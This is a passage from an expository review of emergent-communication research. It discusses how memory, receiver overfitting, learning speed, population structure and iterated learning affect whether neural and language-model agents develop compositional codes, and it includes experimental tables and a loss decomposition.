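The kind of memory an agent has may matter as much as the amount. Talebirad and colleagues compared five memory designs using two copies of the language model GPT-5.4-mini. The eight objects were circles or squares, red or blue, and small or large. In each of 200 rounds, both agents saw the same four objects, so a random guess would be right 25% of the time. Only the sender knew which object was the target, but both agents were told after each round.

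The models' weights did not change, so the agents could learn only from what appeared in their prompts. In every design, this included the last 20 rounds. Four of the designs added one of the following:

- a shared table of signals that had worked, which the experimenters' program kept up to date;
- a private notebook of up to 150 words, which the agent rewrote every round;
- a private list with ten slots, in which the agent could change one entry per round;
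- the same list with an extra note for general rules.

The table shows results for the last 50 rounds, averaged over three runs, with 27 possible messages. An object counts as sharing a message if its most common message is also another object's most common message.

| Memory beyond the last 20 rounds | Accuracy | Topographic similarity | Objects sharing a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared table | 82.7% | −0.002 | 25% |
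| None | 66.0% | 0.35 | 75% |
| Private notebook | 65.3% | 0.00 | 25% |
| Private list | 52.7% | 0.18 | 63% |
| Private list and general note | 46.0% | 0.12 | 46% |

The success of the unstructured code in the first row fits the idea that agents with a good enough memory don't need a compositional code. But the shared table's format also made a holistic code the easy choice, because it listed whole messages with whole objects. The sender's instructions may have encouraged this too, since they required the same signal each time for the same object and distinct signals for different objects, but included nothing about describing the parts.

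The private lists helped the agents organise their signals early on, but later filled up with outdated and contradictory entries. The extra note was meant for general rules about the code, such as which position gives the colour, but by about round 30 it contained reminders that mostly repeated the agents' instructions.

In the second row, the agents with no extra memory had the highest topographic similarity, but three quarters of their objects shared a message with another object. Their score is weak evidence that a poor memory creates structure, because a code can also score high by leaving out an attribute. Suppose a code names colour and shape but never size. Every object then shares its message with one other, and the receiver has to guess only when both are among the four candidates. This happens in three rounds out of seven, so the pair can succeed 79% of the time with a code whose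 topographic similarity is 0.73. One sender with a notebook planned to do almost this, writing "Use color+shape as primary code; size only if needed". Its receiver kept a list of whole messages, and the pair was still right 88% of the time.

The differences in similarity are also uncertain. Across the three runs in each design, the standard deviation was 0.23 with no extra memory and 0.22 with the shared table, so the gap between 0.35 and −0.002 could be due to chance.

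### Notebooks and spare messages

Talebirad and colleagues then varied the number of possible messages, comparing agents that had a notebook with agents that could see only the last 20 rounds. The first row of the table shows averages over eight runs, and the other rows show averages over three.

| Possible messages | Accuracy, notebook | Accuracy, no notebook | Topographic similarity, notebook | Topographic similarity, no notebook |
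|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 54% | 54% | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 25 | 87% | 75% | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| 64 | 76% | 58% | 0.26 | 0.25 |

The notebook made no difference to accuracy when the agents had eight messages available, but it helped when they had more messages than they needed. In single runs with 125 messages, agents with a notebook reached 90% accuracy and those without one reached 68%.

Results were unreliable when the agents had eight messages, exactly enough for the eight objects. Each run ended with an accuracy of either at least 66% or at most 56%. If a tight channel encouraged compositional codes, eight messages should have been ideal. Talebirad and colleagues explain the unreliability by how hard mistakes are to repair. If the sender uses one message for two objects early on, only one message is left unused, and both agents have to adopt it for the same object. With 25 messages, the sender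 has many unused ones to choose from. For the notebook agents, the difference in accuracy between eight and 25 messages was statistically significant (p = 0.024).

More history did not make up for the lack of a notebook. With 64 messages, agents without a notebook were right 50%, 34%, 52% and 52% of the time when they could see the last 5, 10, 20 and 40 rounds, respectively. With a notebook and only ten rounds of history, they were right 94% of the time. These figures come from one run each, but they suggest that agents benefit from writing down the conventions they have worked out. But senders sometimes gave an established signal a new meaning, which made the receiver's notes wrong.

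Talebirad and colleagues report that both agents usually ended up with lookup tables. None of the private memories was small enough to prevent this. The list had ten slots for eight objects, and a 150-word notebook could easily hold eight entries. The study is therefore better evidence about how memory helps agents agree on a code than about whether a shortage of memory makes the code compositional.

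### What a memory limit can rule out

A strict enough limit on memory would rule out a full lookup table but leave several other possibilities. Agents can give the same message to several objects, as the language models without extra memory did, and get a lower reward. They can also fail to learn the game, as some of Resnick and colleagues' smaller networks did.

Even agents that never fail could use a compact code that is not compositional. Kharitonov and Baroni's sum-and-difference code and the place-value code are both entangled, but their rules take far less space than a table. A limit on memory does not determine whether agents prefer a compositional code to these, because that depends on what their networks learn easily.

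Limits on different kinds of memory rule out different codes. The memoryless answerer of Kottur and colleagues did not retain the previous question, which ruled out codes that spread an attribute over both replies. Resnick and colleagues treat this as a case of reduced capacity, but the agent could still store as many entries as before.

This hypothesis is hard to test properly because parameters do more than store information. Galke and Raviv (2024) argue in *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* that researchers can't simply shrink a network to the theoretical minimum, because networks need spare parameters to learn well. A network too small to memorise the objects may also be too small to find a compositional code by gradient descent, even if it could represent one.

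With language models as agents, experimenters can limit storage without shrinking the network. In Talebirad and colleagues' game, for example, a list of six single-entry slots would have room for two colours, two shapes and two sizes, but not for all eight whole objects. The history of recent rounds would also have to be short, or the agents could use it as extra storage. Even then, they might fill the slots with six of the objects and guess the other two.

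## How sender and receiver overfit to each other

A receiver with plenty of memory can also affect the code through the sender. If the receiver can learn any message the sender invents, training doesn't push the sender to make its messages easy to learn. *Emergent Communication* uses this idea to explain why agents' codes lack structure. It splits the loss into two parts and shows that one of them stops being useful in ordinary training.

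### Splitting the loss in two

In a reconstruction game, both agents try to minimise

loss = −E[ log ρ(x | m) ],

where x is the object, m is the message, and ρ(x | m) is the probability that the receiver gives to the right object. E is the average over all rounds. Object x comes up with probability p(x), and the sender then chooses message m with probability π(m | x).

Start with a receiver that reads the sender's messages as well as anyone could. By Bayes' rule, it would give object x the probability

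ρ*(x | m) = p(x) π(m | x) / Σ p(x′) π(m | x′),

where the sum covers every object x′. The top of the fraction is how often the sender sees x and sends m, and the bottom is how often it sends m at all. This ideal reading depends only on the sender.

A real receiver's log-probability equals the ideal one plus a correction:

log ρ(x | m) = log ρ*(x | m) + log [ ρ(x | m) / ρ*(x | m) ].

Averaging over all rounds and changing the sign gives

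loss = H(X | M) + E[ D( ρ*(· | m) ‖ ρ(· | m) ) ].

H(X | M), the information term, measures how uncertain an ideal receiver remains about the object X after seeing the message M. It is zero when no two objects share a message. The rest is the co-adaptation term, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ ρ* log(ρ*/ρ). D measures how far the receiver's distribution over objects, ρ, is from the ideal receiver's, ρ*, and is zero only if the two are the same.

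Suppose the four coloured shapes are equally likely, and the sender uses aa for both red objects and a separate message for each green one. An ideal receiver that gets aa assigns 50% probability to each red object, which is one bit of uncertainty. This happens in half of all rounds, so the information term is 0.5 bits. Now suppose the real receiver reads the other messages perfectly but, when it gets aa, assigns 90% probability to the red square and 10% to the red circle. The divergence for aa is 0.74 bits, so the co-adaptation term is 0.37 bits and the total loss is 0.87 bits. Training the receiver further could remove the co-adaptation term, but the information term will remain until the sender uses a different message for each red object.

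The receiver can therefore reduce only the co-adaptation term, while the sender can reduce both. *Emergent Communication* proves similar results for discrimination games and for agents that get a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

### How memorising removes the pressure

Code A (compositional) and code B (entangled) both describe the four objects unambiguously, so their information terms are zero. Only the co-adaptation term can differ between them, and whether it does depends on the receiver.

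The table shows the average loss, in bits, of two hypothetical receivers. The first is half-trained and reads the shape from the first symbol and the colour from the second, as in code A, with 90% confidence in each. With code B, it gets the colour of both circles wrong. The second has memorised whichever code the sender uses and always assigns the right object a probability of 99%.

| Receiver | Code A | Code B |
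|---|---|---|
| Reads one attribute from each symbol | 0.30 | 1.89 |
| Has memorised every message | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Unlike the half-trained receiver, the memorising receiver gives the sender no incentive to prefer code A. If training includes only some of the objects, the receiver can memorise their messages and bring the loss close to zero, even if the code has no pattern that extends to the other objects. *Emergent Communication* calls this co-adaptation overfitting, in which the agents agree on the training objects but not on the rest.

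The argument also depends on the assumption that compositional codes are easier for partly trained receivers to read, because the co-adaptation term only rewards codes that suit the receiver. Kharitonov and Baroni's receivers, for example, learned the sum-and-difference code faster when they had to output sums and differences.

### 4,000 objects out of a million

The experiment used objects with six attributes of ten values each, which makes a million possible objects. The agents trained on 4,000 of these, with another 1,000 kept for validation and 1,000 for testing. Both agents were LSTMs with 128 units. Messages had up to ten symbols from an alphabet of ten, so there were far more possible messages than objects.

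To measure the two terms, the researchers froze a trained sender and receiver, then trained a new "probe" receiver on the sender's messages until it stopped improving. The probe's remaining loss is an estimate of the information term, and the original receiver's additional loss is an estimate of the co-adaptation term.

In ordinary training, the information term soon fell to nearly zero for both training and test objects. The co-adaptation term kept falling for training objects but rose for test objects. So the sender gave new objects distinct messages, but the receiver could not decode them.

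The researchers then compared three ways of training the receiver:

- A continuous receiver learned alongside the sender throughout, as in most experiments.
- A partly trained receiver started again from random weights after every update to the sender, and then trained for a fixed number of steps before the sender's next update.
- An early-stopped receiver also started again each time, but trained until it stopped improving on the validation objects.

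They also tried to reduce overfitting in a continuous receiver with the standard methods of dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and weight decay, which penalises large weights. Removing layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, also helped.

Generalisation in the table is the average share of attributes that a receiver got right for test objects, where guessing would give 0.10. The researchers measured it with a new, early-stopped receiver, so the scores reflect the sender's code and not overfitting by the original receiver. The last column is the co-adaptation term for test objects, and lower is better. Each figure is an average over six runs.

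| Receiver | Generalisation | Topographic similarity | Co-adaptation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 0.58 | 0.22 | 4.64 |
| With dropout | 0.64 | 0.24 | 4.86 |
| Without layer normalisation | 0.70 | 0.24 | 4.68 |
| With weight decay | 0.72 | 0.25 | 4.29 |
| With weight decay, without layer normalisation | 0.87 | 0.30 | 2.12 |
| Early-stopped | 0.95 | 0.39 | 1.10 |
| Partly trained, best number of steps | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.97 |

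The gain in generalisation is larger than it looks. If errors in the six attributes were independent, a receiver with a score of 0.58 would get a whole object right about 4% of the time, and one with a score of 0.95 would do so about 74% of the time.

The partly trained receivers' results depended heavily on how many steps they trained for between sender updates. With fewer than 50 steps, the agents did badly even on training objects. Between 50 and 250 steps, they did well on both training and new objects. Above 250, they were perfect on training objects, but generalisation dropped to about the level of the continuous receiver, and topographic similarity also fell. Restarting the receiver from random weights is therefore not enough unless it also stops training before it memorises the training objects.

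Resets may still have a separate effect. Weight decay without layer normalisation, which involves no resets, improved generalisation 78% as much as early stopping did, but improved topographic similarity only 47% as much. A new receiver has no learned responses for the sender to match, so the sender may be freer to reorganise its code. Resetting the receiver is also a simple form of transmission to new learners, which the next section covers.

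Applying weight decay to the sender made little difference. With a continuous receiver, generalisation rose from 0.58 to 0.62 and topographic similarity stayed at 0.22. When the receiver already had weight decay and no layer normalisation, generalisation fell from 0.87 to 0.82 and topographic similarity rose from 0.30 to 0.32. The receiver therefore seems to be the main source of overfitting.

Co-adaptation itself is useful. When the researchers removed the co-adaptation term from the sender's loss, so that the sender only had to be unambiguous, generalisation was 15 percentage points lower than in ordinary training. Increasing the term's weight made training unstable. The researchers think this is because an untrained receiver guesses almost evenly among all objects, and the sender can match those guesses by making its messages meaningless.

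### Compositionality and generalisation again

Chaabouni and colleagues had found almost no correlation between compositionality and generalisation. In the new experiment, the two rose and fell together as the researchers varied the number of training steps for partly trained receivers. Pairs with continuously trained receivers were all in a small region at the overfitted end of this range. *Emergent Communication* suggests that earlier experimenters missed the correlation because they trained their receivers continuously and so saw only this region.

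Overfitting can only partly explain why agents invent holistic codes. In Chaabouni and colleagues' largest setting, topographic similarity varied widely even among codes with nearly perfect test accuracy. Receivers using these codes identified almost every new object correctly, so they had not overfit to the training objects, yet some of the codes were thoroughly entangled. Overfitting therefore explains why agents fail on new objects better than it explains why they entangle attributes.

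The amount of training data could explain the difference. Chaabouni and colleagues trained their agents on 90% of all objects, compared with 0.4% here. Resnick and colleagues also used a million objects, but trained on nearly all of them and rarely saw overfitting. With little data, agents may need a regular code to generalise, and a continuous receiver has a chance to memorise.

The new correlation also does not prove that compositional codes cause better generalisation. Changing the receiver's training could improve both separately.

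### Low scores and natural images

Even the best average topographic similarity, 0.42, is far below 1. The measure may account for part of the gap, since it penalises synonyms and variable word order, and the agents had many spare messages. But *Emergent Communication* gives no scores for positional disentanglement, so it is unclear whether symbols came closer to standing for single attributes. The best results also use the number of steps and the weight decay and dropout settings that worked best in these same experiments, so they may look slightly better than they should.

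The researchers repeated the comparison in a discrimination game with 1,000 candidate images, using celebrity photographs from CelebA and everyday images from ImageNet. With the full training sets, continuous receivers already generalised well, so early stopping could add little. Early stopping helped more when the agents trained on only a hundredth of the images.

| Images | Generalisation, continuous | Generalisation, early-stopped | Topographic similarity, continuous | Topographic similarity, early-stopped |
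|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, 2,123 training images | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| ImageNet, 12,683 training images | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Generalisation improved a great deal on the celebrity photographs, but topographic similarity hardly changed. To calculate topographic similarity, the researchers compared images by the output of a pretrained network. When they compared the celebrities by labelled attributes instead, all the scores were between 0.13 and 0.15, whichever receiver they used. They conclude that topographic similarity does not capture the structure of codes for images. That may be right, but the results would look the same if the codes had become easier to extend without becoming more compositional.

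Nobody seems to have repeated the main experiment since it appeared in 2022. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* lists it among studies that use only two agents and so cannot show how a convention spreads through a community. In that paper's model, every agent both sends and receives, and receivers learn to imitate the symbols they get. The more widely a population shared its conventions, the easier the code was to learn. But each message was a single symbol, so this result is not evidence about compositionality.

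### Fast senders and slow receivers

If a receiver that learns too well removes the pressure on the sender, slowing the receiver down should restore that pressure. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication*, before researchers had split the loss in two. Their reconstruction game had 256 objects with four attributes of four values each, and training used 80% of the objects. They gave each agent a probability, from 1% to 100%, of updating its weights after each round. An agent with a low probability learns slowly, but it uses the same network and plays the same game.

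The first experiments used small groups of two senders and two receivers. Codes were more compositional when the senders learned faster than the receivers. When all the agents learned at the same speed, that speed had no significant effect on compositionality.

Rita and colleagues explain this by considering the two extremes. If the receiver learns much faster than the sender, it learns to read the current code almost perfectly before the sender changes it again. The sender then gets the full reward as soon as each object has its own message, so nearly any one-to-one code will do, and only the information term of the loss is left. If the sender learns much faster, it has time to find the messages that the current receiver reads best. The researchers suggest that such senders develop codes that slow receivers can learn easily, but they did not test this directly.

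Changing the sizes of the networks had a similar but weaker effect. Codes tended to be more compositional when senders had more units than receivers. But size and speed are hard to separate, because larger networks learn faster. New receivers with 512, 128 and 32 units needed about 50, 100 and 250 batches of data, respectively, to learn a fixed sender's code to 95% accuracy. New senders of the same sizes needed about 100, 250 and 900 batches to learn to communicate with a fixed receiver. Some effects that look like limits on memory may therefore be effects of learning speed.

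Researchers next asked whether larger groups of agents would develop more structured codes, as larger groups of people do in experiments. The table gives rank correlations for all these comparisons.

| What varied | Correlation with topographic similarity | Correlation with accuracy on new objects |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's speed relative to receiver's | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| Sender's size relative to receiver's | 0.33 | 0.09 |
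| Group size, all agents equally fast | −0.15 | −0.14 |
| Group size, agents with different speeds | 0.21 | −0.04 |

Larger groups had no advantage when all agents learned at the same speed. When speeds varied, going from two senders and two receivers to 20 of each raised topographic similarity by 22% on average and halved its variation between runs. Accuracy on new objects stayed about the same. With a narrower range of speeds, the increase in topographic similarity was very small.

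A larger group is more likely to include a very slow receiver. Rita and colleagues think such receivers act as a bottleneck that forces senders to structure their messages. The large mixed groups still did worse than the best small groups with fast senders and slow receivers, so group size seems to matter mainly because larger groups are more likely to contain useful differences in speed.

### Overfitting to partners

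Adding more partners doesn't prevent overfitting in ordinary population training, because every receiver learns from every sender. *Revisiting Populations in Multi-Agent Communication* (Michel, Rita and colleagues, 2023) shows that all the receivers then have the same ideal reading, which is the Bayes' rule formula above applied to the mixture of all the senders' codes. A private code that suits one receiver can therefore suit them all, and the group is solving the same problem as a single pair, whatever its size. Senders don't even need to share a code, as long as no two of them use the same message for different objects.

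Michel and colleagues made one change, which was to pair each receiver with one sender and let it learn only from that sender. Senders were still rewarded for communicating with other receivers, so each sender had to be understood by receivers that had never trained on its messages and therefore could not have memorised them.

In one test, 20 sender-receiver pairs were arranged in a ring, and each interacted only with its two neighbours during training. The researchers then tested communication between pairs that had never interacted. The attribute lists in the table had four attributes with ten values each.

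| Objects | Partners | Ordinary training | Receivers learn from one sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute lists | Familiar | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Attribute lists | New | 7.8% | 40.4% |
| ImageNet photographs | Familiar | 97.1% | 99.8% |
| ImageNet photographs | New | 5.4% | 96.2% |

With ordinary training on photographs, accuracy between agents that had not trained together rose for about ten passes through the data and then fell, while accuracy between training partners stayed high. This looks like the overfitting in the experiment with a million objects, but here the agents overfitted to their partners rather than to particular objects.

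The compositionality experiments used groups in which every sender interacted with every receiver. With ordinary training, topographic similarity was about 0.30 for both three and 20 pairs. When each receiver learned from only one sender, groups of 20 scored about 0.10 higher than groups of five. In groups of ten, topographic similarity dropped when receivers had a 10% chance of learning from other senders, and kept falling as that chance increased. All these groups had more than 99% accuracy, so the reward alone would not have revealed the difference.

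*Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context* (2026) also warns that a single pair's conventions can overfit to one partner, and argues for more diverse listeners. People also adapt to particular partners, but the paper cites evidence that they settle on more general habits when adapting brings no advantage.

### Getting stuck early

Reinforcement learning can also make agents keep whatever code they happen to start with. When a message succeeds, the sender becomes more likely to use it again and less likely to try alternatives, so the receiver gets more practice at reading that message.

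The mathematics of REINFORCE shows how strong this effect can be. If the sender chooses among messages with a softmax function, the average update to its score for message m is proportional to

π(m | x) · (Rₘ − R̄),

where Rₘ is the average reward for that message and R̄ is the average over all the messages the sender might choose for object x. Suppose the old message earns 0.9 on average and a new one would earn 1. If the sender uses each half the time, the new message's update is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. If it uses the new one only 1% of the time, the update is 0.01 × 0.099, or about 0.001, which is 25 times smaller. In practice, the new message would probably not earn 1 either, because the receiver has hardly ever seen it. This is one reason experimenters add a term that keeps the sender's choices varied.

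*Modeling Emergent Lexicon Formation with a Self-Reinforcing Stochastic Process* (2022) introduces FiLex, a model of how vocabularies form. It builds on the "Chinese restaurant process", in which each new customer usually joins a table with a probability proportional to the number of people already there. Similarly, the more often agents use a word, the more likely they are to use it again. The model predicts how varied a vocabulary will be, but not whether its words stand for separate attributes.

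Lock-in can also keep agents from finding a good code they could use. In *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (2026), two agents had to control their movements and exchange two-bit messages. When the researchers gave them a working code, it solved the task and survived further training, but agents that had to invent their own did not find one as good. The size of the gap is uncertain, because the agents given a code also had twice as much training and had inherited movement skills. Early lock-in is only one possible reason the other agents failed to find a better code, and the experiment did not examine compositionality.

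*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) notes that usual analyses of communication games do not guarantee that agents reach the best equilibrium. Even such a guarantee would not favour compositional codes, since holistic ones can be equally good.

Lock-in would explain why the same set-up produces different kinds of code. In Kaszyński's game with two-symbol messages, only about half of the runs produced compositional codes. Random differences at the start may have determined which code each pair settled on. To test this, researchers could save a pair early in training, resume training many times with different random seeds, and see how often the final codes are of the same kind.

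## What happens when no new learner has to pick up the code

Two agents that have settled on an arbitrary code can keep it indefinitely, because each has already learned every message it will need. But a newcomer sees only some of the messages before it has to use the code, and it can work out the rest only if they follow a pattern. If each newcomer then learns from the previous one, regular messages tend to outlast arbitrary ones.

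Linguists call this process iterated learning, and many think it explains much of the structure of human language. It also suggests one reason neural agents invent holistic codes. In the usual experiment, one sender and one receiver train together, and no other agent has to learn their code.

### A chain in which each learner sees half the objects

Suppose there are 16 objects, in four colours and four shapes. Each learner sees the messages for eight of them, chosen at random, and then has to name all 16 for the next learner.

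If the code is holistic, the learner can copy the eight messages it has seen but must make up the other eight. The next learner sees about half of the original messages that remain, so their number falls on average from 16 to 8, 4, 2 and then 1. The code never becomes stable, because every learner invents half of it.

If the code is compositional, the learner can name an unseen object as long as it has seen the same colour and the same shape in other objects. On average, it can rebuild 14.8 of the 16 messages. In 30% of cases, the eight objects it has seen lack some colour or shape. It then has to make up a word for that value, but the new word can still fit the pattern. These figures assume that the learner knows which part of a message names which attribute.

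Patterns can also start by chance. Suppose the messages for the red square and the red circle both begin with "a". A learner who sees both might take "a" to mean red and use it for the other two red objects. The next learner can then pick up the pattern if it sees at least two of the four red objects, and it has a 72% chance of doing so. An arbitrary message survives only if the learner sees the object it names, which has a 50% chance.

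Kirby (2007), in *The Evolution of Meaning-space Structure through Iterated Learning*, simulated a similar chain with 100 objects, in which each learner heard 50 randomly chosen utterances. Learners did not invent names for objects they couldn't describe. With a holistic code, the share of objects that speakers could name fell to 45%, 22% and 13% over the first three generations, from 100% at the start, and reached zero by the eighth. With a compositional code, the share stayed at 100%. Hearing more utterances only slowed the loss. When each learner heard 400, speakers of a holistic code could still name 61% of objects after 50 generations and 31% after 300.

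A fixed pair of agents never has to teach its code to a new learner. Both agents see every object repeatedly, so a holistic code is as stable for them as a compositional one.

### People learning an alien language

Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008), in *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, ran four such chains of ten people each. Participants had to learn an "alien" language that labelled 27 pictures of moving objects, one for each combination of three colours, three shapes and three movements. At the start of each chain, the labels were random strings of letters. Each participant studied the labels for about half of the pictures and then had to label all 27. The next participant learned from those answers, with a different half held back.

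Nobody knew that their answers would go to another participant, and many did not even notice that the test included new pictures. They were trying to copy the language, so they had no reason to improve it on purpose.

The languages became much easier to learn. Kirby and colleagues measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much each participant's labels differed from the previous participant's. This error fell by an average of 0.75 between the first and last generations. Late in some chains, participants reproduced every label exactly, including those for pictures they had never seen.

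But the languages had become easy by losing words. By the eighth generation of one chain, *tuge* meant anything that moved horizontally and *poi* meant anything that moved in a spiral. Three more words distinguished bouncing objects by shape. None of the five words expressed colour. In a reconstruction game, players using five words for 27 objects would succeed at most 19% of the time.

In a second experiment, the researchers filtered the labels before each participant saw them. If several pictures shared a label, the researchers kept only one of them in the training set, so that ambiguous words could not spread. The table gives the range across the four chains.

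| Number of different words | Start | Generation 1 | Generation 5 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 27 | 17–24 | 4–11 | 2–5 |
| With the filter | 27 | 11–26 | 16–21 | 12–23 |

With the filter, the error still fell by an average of 0.43, and the languages again became more structured. In one of them, the ninth participant's words had separate parts for colour, shape and movement, except for *renana*, the word for a bouncing red circle. Three of the four final languages were still quite ambiguous, though, with 12 to 16 words each.

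The result without the filter surprised the team because earlier computer simulations had led them to expect compositional languages, as Kirby explains in a review of this research, *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* (2017). Smith, Tamariz and Kirby (2013) point out in *Linguistic structure is an evolutionary trade-off between simplicity and expressivity* that those simulations usually gave learners a preference for using a different signal for each meaning. An earlier model without this preference had ended up with one word for everything.

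A compositional language could easily have passed from one participant to the next. If a participant studies 14 of the 27 pictures, the chance that at least one colour, shape or movement is missing from those 14 is only about one in 700. A language with only five words is even easier to pass on, and without the filter nothing penalised its ambiguity.

Four chains per experiment is a small sample. *The emergence of linguistic structure in an online iterated learning task* reports a reanalysis in which compositionality rose and then apparently fell. The paper suggests that the fall was due to chance, and describes a new study with 24 chains. Chance may not be the whole explanation, because *Amount of Learning and Signal Stability Modulate Emergence of Structure and Iconicity* found a similar rise and fall in two other experiments.

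### Learning and communication as joint pressures

The filter stood in for the need to be understood. Kirby, Tamariz, Cornish and Smith replaced it with real communication in *Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure* (2015). Two people learned the same random labels for 12 scenes, which combined three shapes with four textures. They then took turns sending each other labels and picking the right scene from several candidates. In some groups, a new pair then learned the labels one of the two had last used, while in others the same pair carried on throughout.

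The chains of new pairs developed compositional languages, with a prefix for the shape and a suffix for the texture, or the reverse. In the fixed pairs, the random language hardly changed. Together with the first experiment from 2008, this gives three outcomes:

| New learners | Communication | Resulting language |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | A few ambiguous words |
| No | Yes | Holistic |
| Yes | Yes | Compositional |

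On this account, learning favours languages that can be compressed into a short description, while communication favours languages that distinguish between meanings. A holistic language distinguishes every meaning but can't be compressed, and a one-word language is easy to compress but distinguishes nothing. A compositional language does fairly well on both counts. Two neural agents that train only with each other are under pressure to communicate, but no new learner has to pick up their code.

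The comparison with neural agents is imperfect because the experimenters gave the human pairs a holistic language to begin with, whereas neural agents have to invent their code. The fixed pairs therefore show only that such a language can persist.

The human participants also already spoke compositional languages, which might have influenced what they produced. Kirby answers that simulated learners with only a general preference for short descriptions produced the same three outcomes. Smith and colleagues describe an early version of this model. It has four meanings, combining two features with two values each, and four two-letter signals, like the game with four coloured shapes. This allows 4⁴ = 256 languages, including ones that use the same signal for several meanings. A new pair learns from 20 examples and then communicates for 40 rounds. With 20 random examples, a learner very rarely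 misses one of the four meanings, so new learners can affect the language even when they see almost all of it. They bring a fresh preference for simplicity, while members of a fixed pair keep adding to their own evidence that the language is holistic.

The word "holistic" is misleading here, because no one-to-one code for four objects can be fully holistic. In the model, a language counts as compositional only if the first letter gives the first feature and the second letter gives the second. The 12 languages labelled holistic include four perfectly compositional codes with the letters in the opposite order. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they needed this restriction to have any holistic languages in such a small game. The model shows that fixed pairs keep a language that their prior preferences disfavour, which is slightly different from showing that they keep one without structure.

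Starting from random labels is also odd, since no human language began that way. Kirby describes an experiment in which people improvised gestures for 16 animations of a ball, which combined four paths with four manners of moving, such as rolling in a circle. Almost all the gestures expressed path and manner at the same time. New participants then learned the gestures from earlier ones, and in some of these chains people began to express the manner first and then the path. Later cohorts of children at deaf schools in Nicaragua made a similar change to the sign language that earlier cohorts had created.

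### Structure without new generations

A code can become compositional without new learners. In *Compositional structure can emerge without generational transmission*, Raviv, Meyer and Lev-Ari (2019) argue that the fixed pairs had an unusually easy task. Each person had only one partner and a small, unchanging set of scenes, so they could memorise a label for every scene.

To make communication more like real life, Raviv and colleagues put people in groups of four, who talked in changing pairs, and kept adding new things to talk about. Although no new members joined, the languages became significantly more structured over time, and the groups settled on shared, compositional vocabularies.

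Both changes make a holistic language harder to maintain. People with several partners have to remember each one's labels or agree on every label with all of them. When new meanings appear, they need labels that the others can understand at first sight, which is the same problem posed by a picture held back from a new learner. These groups faced much of the pressure that comes with new generations, even though their members stayed the same. The groups differed from the fixed pairs in both respects, so the comparison does not show whether partners or meanings mattered more.

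Even fixed pairs sometimes invent compositional codes. Raviv and colleagues cite an experiment by Selten and Warglien (2007) in which 12% of pairs did so when they used strings of consonants to describe shapes and patterns. So the 2015 result is better evidence that new learners greatly increase the chance of a compositional code than that they are necessary for one.

Training neural agents on many different objects may have a similar effect. In Chaabouni and colleagues' experiments, agents trained on large sets of objects developed codes that extended to new objects without new learners replacing old ones, although the codes were still entangled.

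### New learners among neural agents

Guo and colleagues tried iterated learning in the game where agents communicate how many objects of two types are in a set. Each generation has three phases:

1. **Learning.** A new sender, with random weights, learns to reproduce the previous sender's messages.
2. **Interaction.** The new sender and a receiver play the game, and both train until they succeed reliably.
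3. **Transmission.** The sender names the sets, and its messages become the lessons for the next sender.

The first sender has nobody to learn from, so it starts with the second phase. There are only 35 or 36 possible sets, depending on the form of the input, and each new sender gets 2,000 examples, so it sees a message for every set. But the learning phase lasts just long enough to learn a compositional code completely, so a sender that gets a less regular code may run out of time and pass on an imperfect copy.

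An imperfect copy of a code can be more regular than the original, as Ren and colleagues found with senders that were still learning a shuffled code. If the learning phase ends early enough, the agents go on to use the more regular version.

Topographic similarity kept rising over the generations when the agents received the counts directly or saw images of the objects. The final code was clearly compositional with counts, and highly regular but imperfect with images. No compositional code developed when the agents received unordered bags of items. Fixed pairs, which had no new learners, never developed one either. There was only one run per condition, but the failure with bags is still informative because receivers in that condition also found a compositional code harder to learn than the agents' own. New learners seem to favour whichever code they learn fastest.

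Ren and colleagues used the same three phases in 2020 and also obtained compositional codes, while their uninterrupted pairs did not. In their theoretical model, the learning phase favours regular codes and the interaction phase removes ambiguous ones, which is the same explanation given for human language, applied to neural agents. Cogswell and colleagues also added generations of agents to the question-and-answer game of Kottur and colleagues.

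Fushan Li and Michael Bowling (2019) periodically replaced the receivers with untrained ones but kept the sender and its weights. A sender whose code is slow to learn gets little reward for a long time after each replacement, so training favors messages that are easier to learn. Guo and colleagues credit Li and Bowling with the hypothesis that compositional codes are easier for receivers to learn. Chaabouni and colleagues later found that new receivers usually did learn such codes faster.

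The bottleneck can be much tighter than in these games. In *Evolving language compositionality in a frequency-structured meaning space*, De Ponte, Gaines-White and colleagues (2026) used 16-bit strings for both meanings and signals, so there were 65,536 of each. A pupil learned from only 320 of its tutor's meaning-signal pairs, about 0.5% of the language. It also practised turning other meanings into signals and back again, without being told the tutor's signals for them. This practice favours distinct signals, as communication does. In 30 trials, the languages became almost perfectly compositional, unambiguous and stable within about 20 generations.

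De Ponte and colleagues then made some meanings much more frequent than others, as in human languages. The languages still became compositional, but the signals for the most frequent meanings took longer to conform. Pupils met these signals often enough to memorise them whole, while signals for rare meanings had to follow the general pattern or disappear. Similarly, the very common English verb "to be" is highly irregular, while the rarer "to research" is regular.

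The result was very different when the researchers made some features more common than others. The most common feature was present in half of all meanings, the next in a quarter, and the rarest in about 3%. Stability stayed close to zero, and compositionality fluctuated around 0.4. Pupils learned the common features well but had too little evidence about the rare ones, so each new pupil changed the language again. New learners therefore help only if they can learn what the parts of the language mean from their sample.

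### Small gains with images

Iterated learning has had less effect on agents that communicate about images. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* tested several versions in a reconstruction game with two datasets. Shapes3D contains scenes that vary in six attributes, such as floor colour and object shape, and MPI3D contains images of a robot arm that vary in seven. The table gives average topographic similarity over ten runs.

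| Training | Shapes3D | MPI3D |
|---|---|---|
| No new learners | 0.244 | 0.133 |
| New sender copies the old sender's messages | 0.257 | 0.135 |
| New sender aims for the same final image | 0.283 | 0.156 |
| Full method, called CELEBI | 0.292 | 0.153 |

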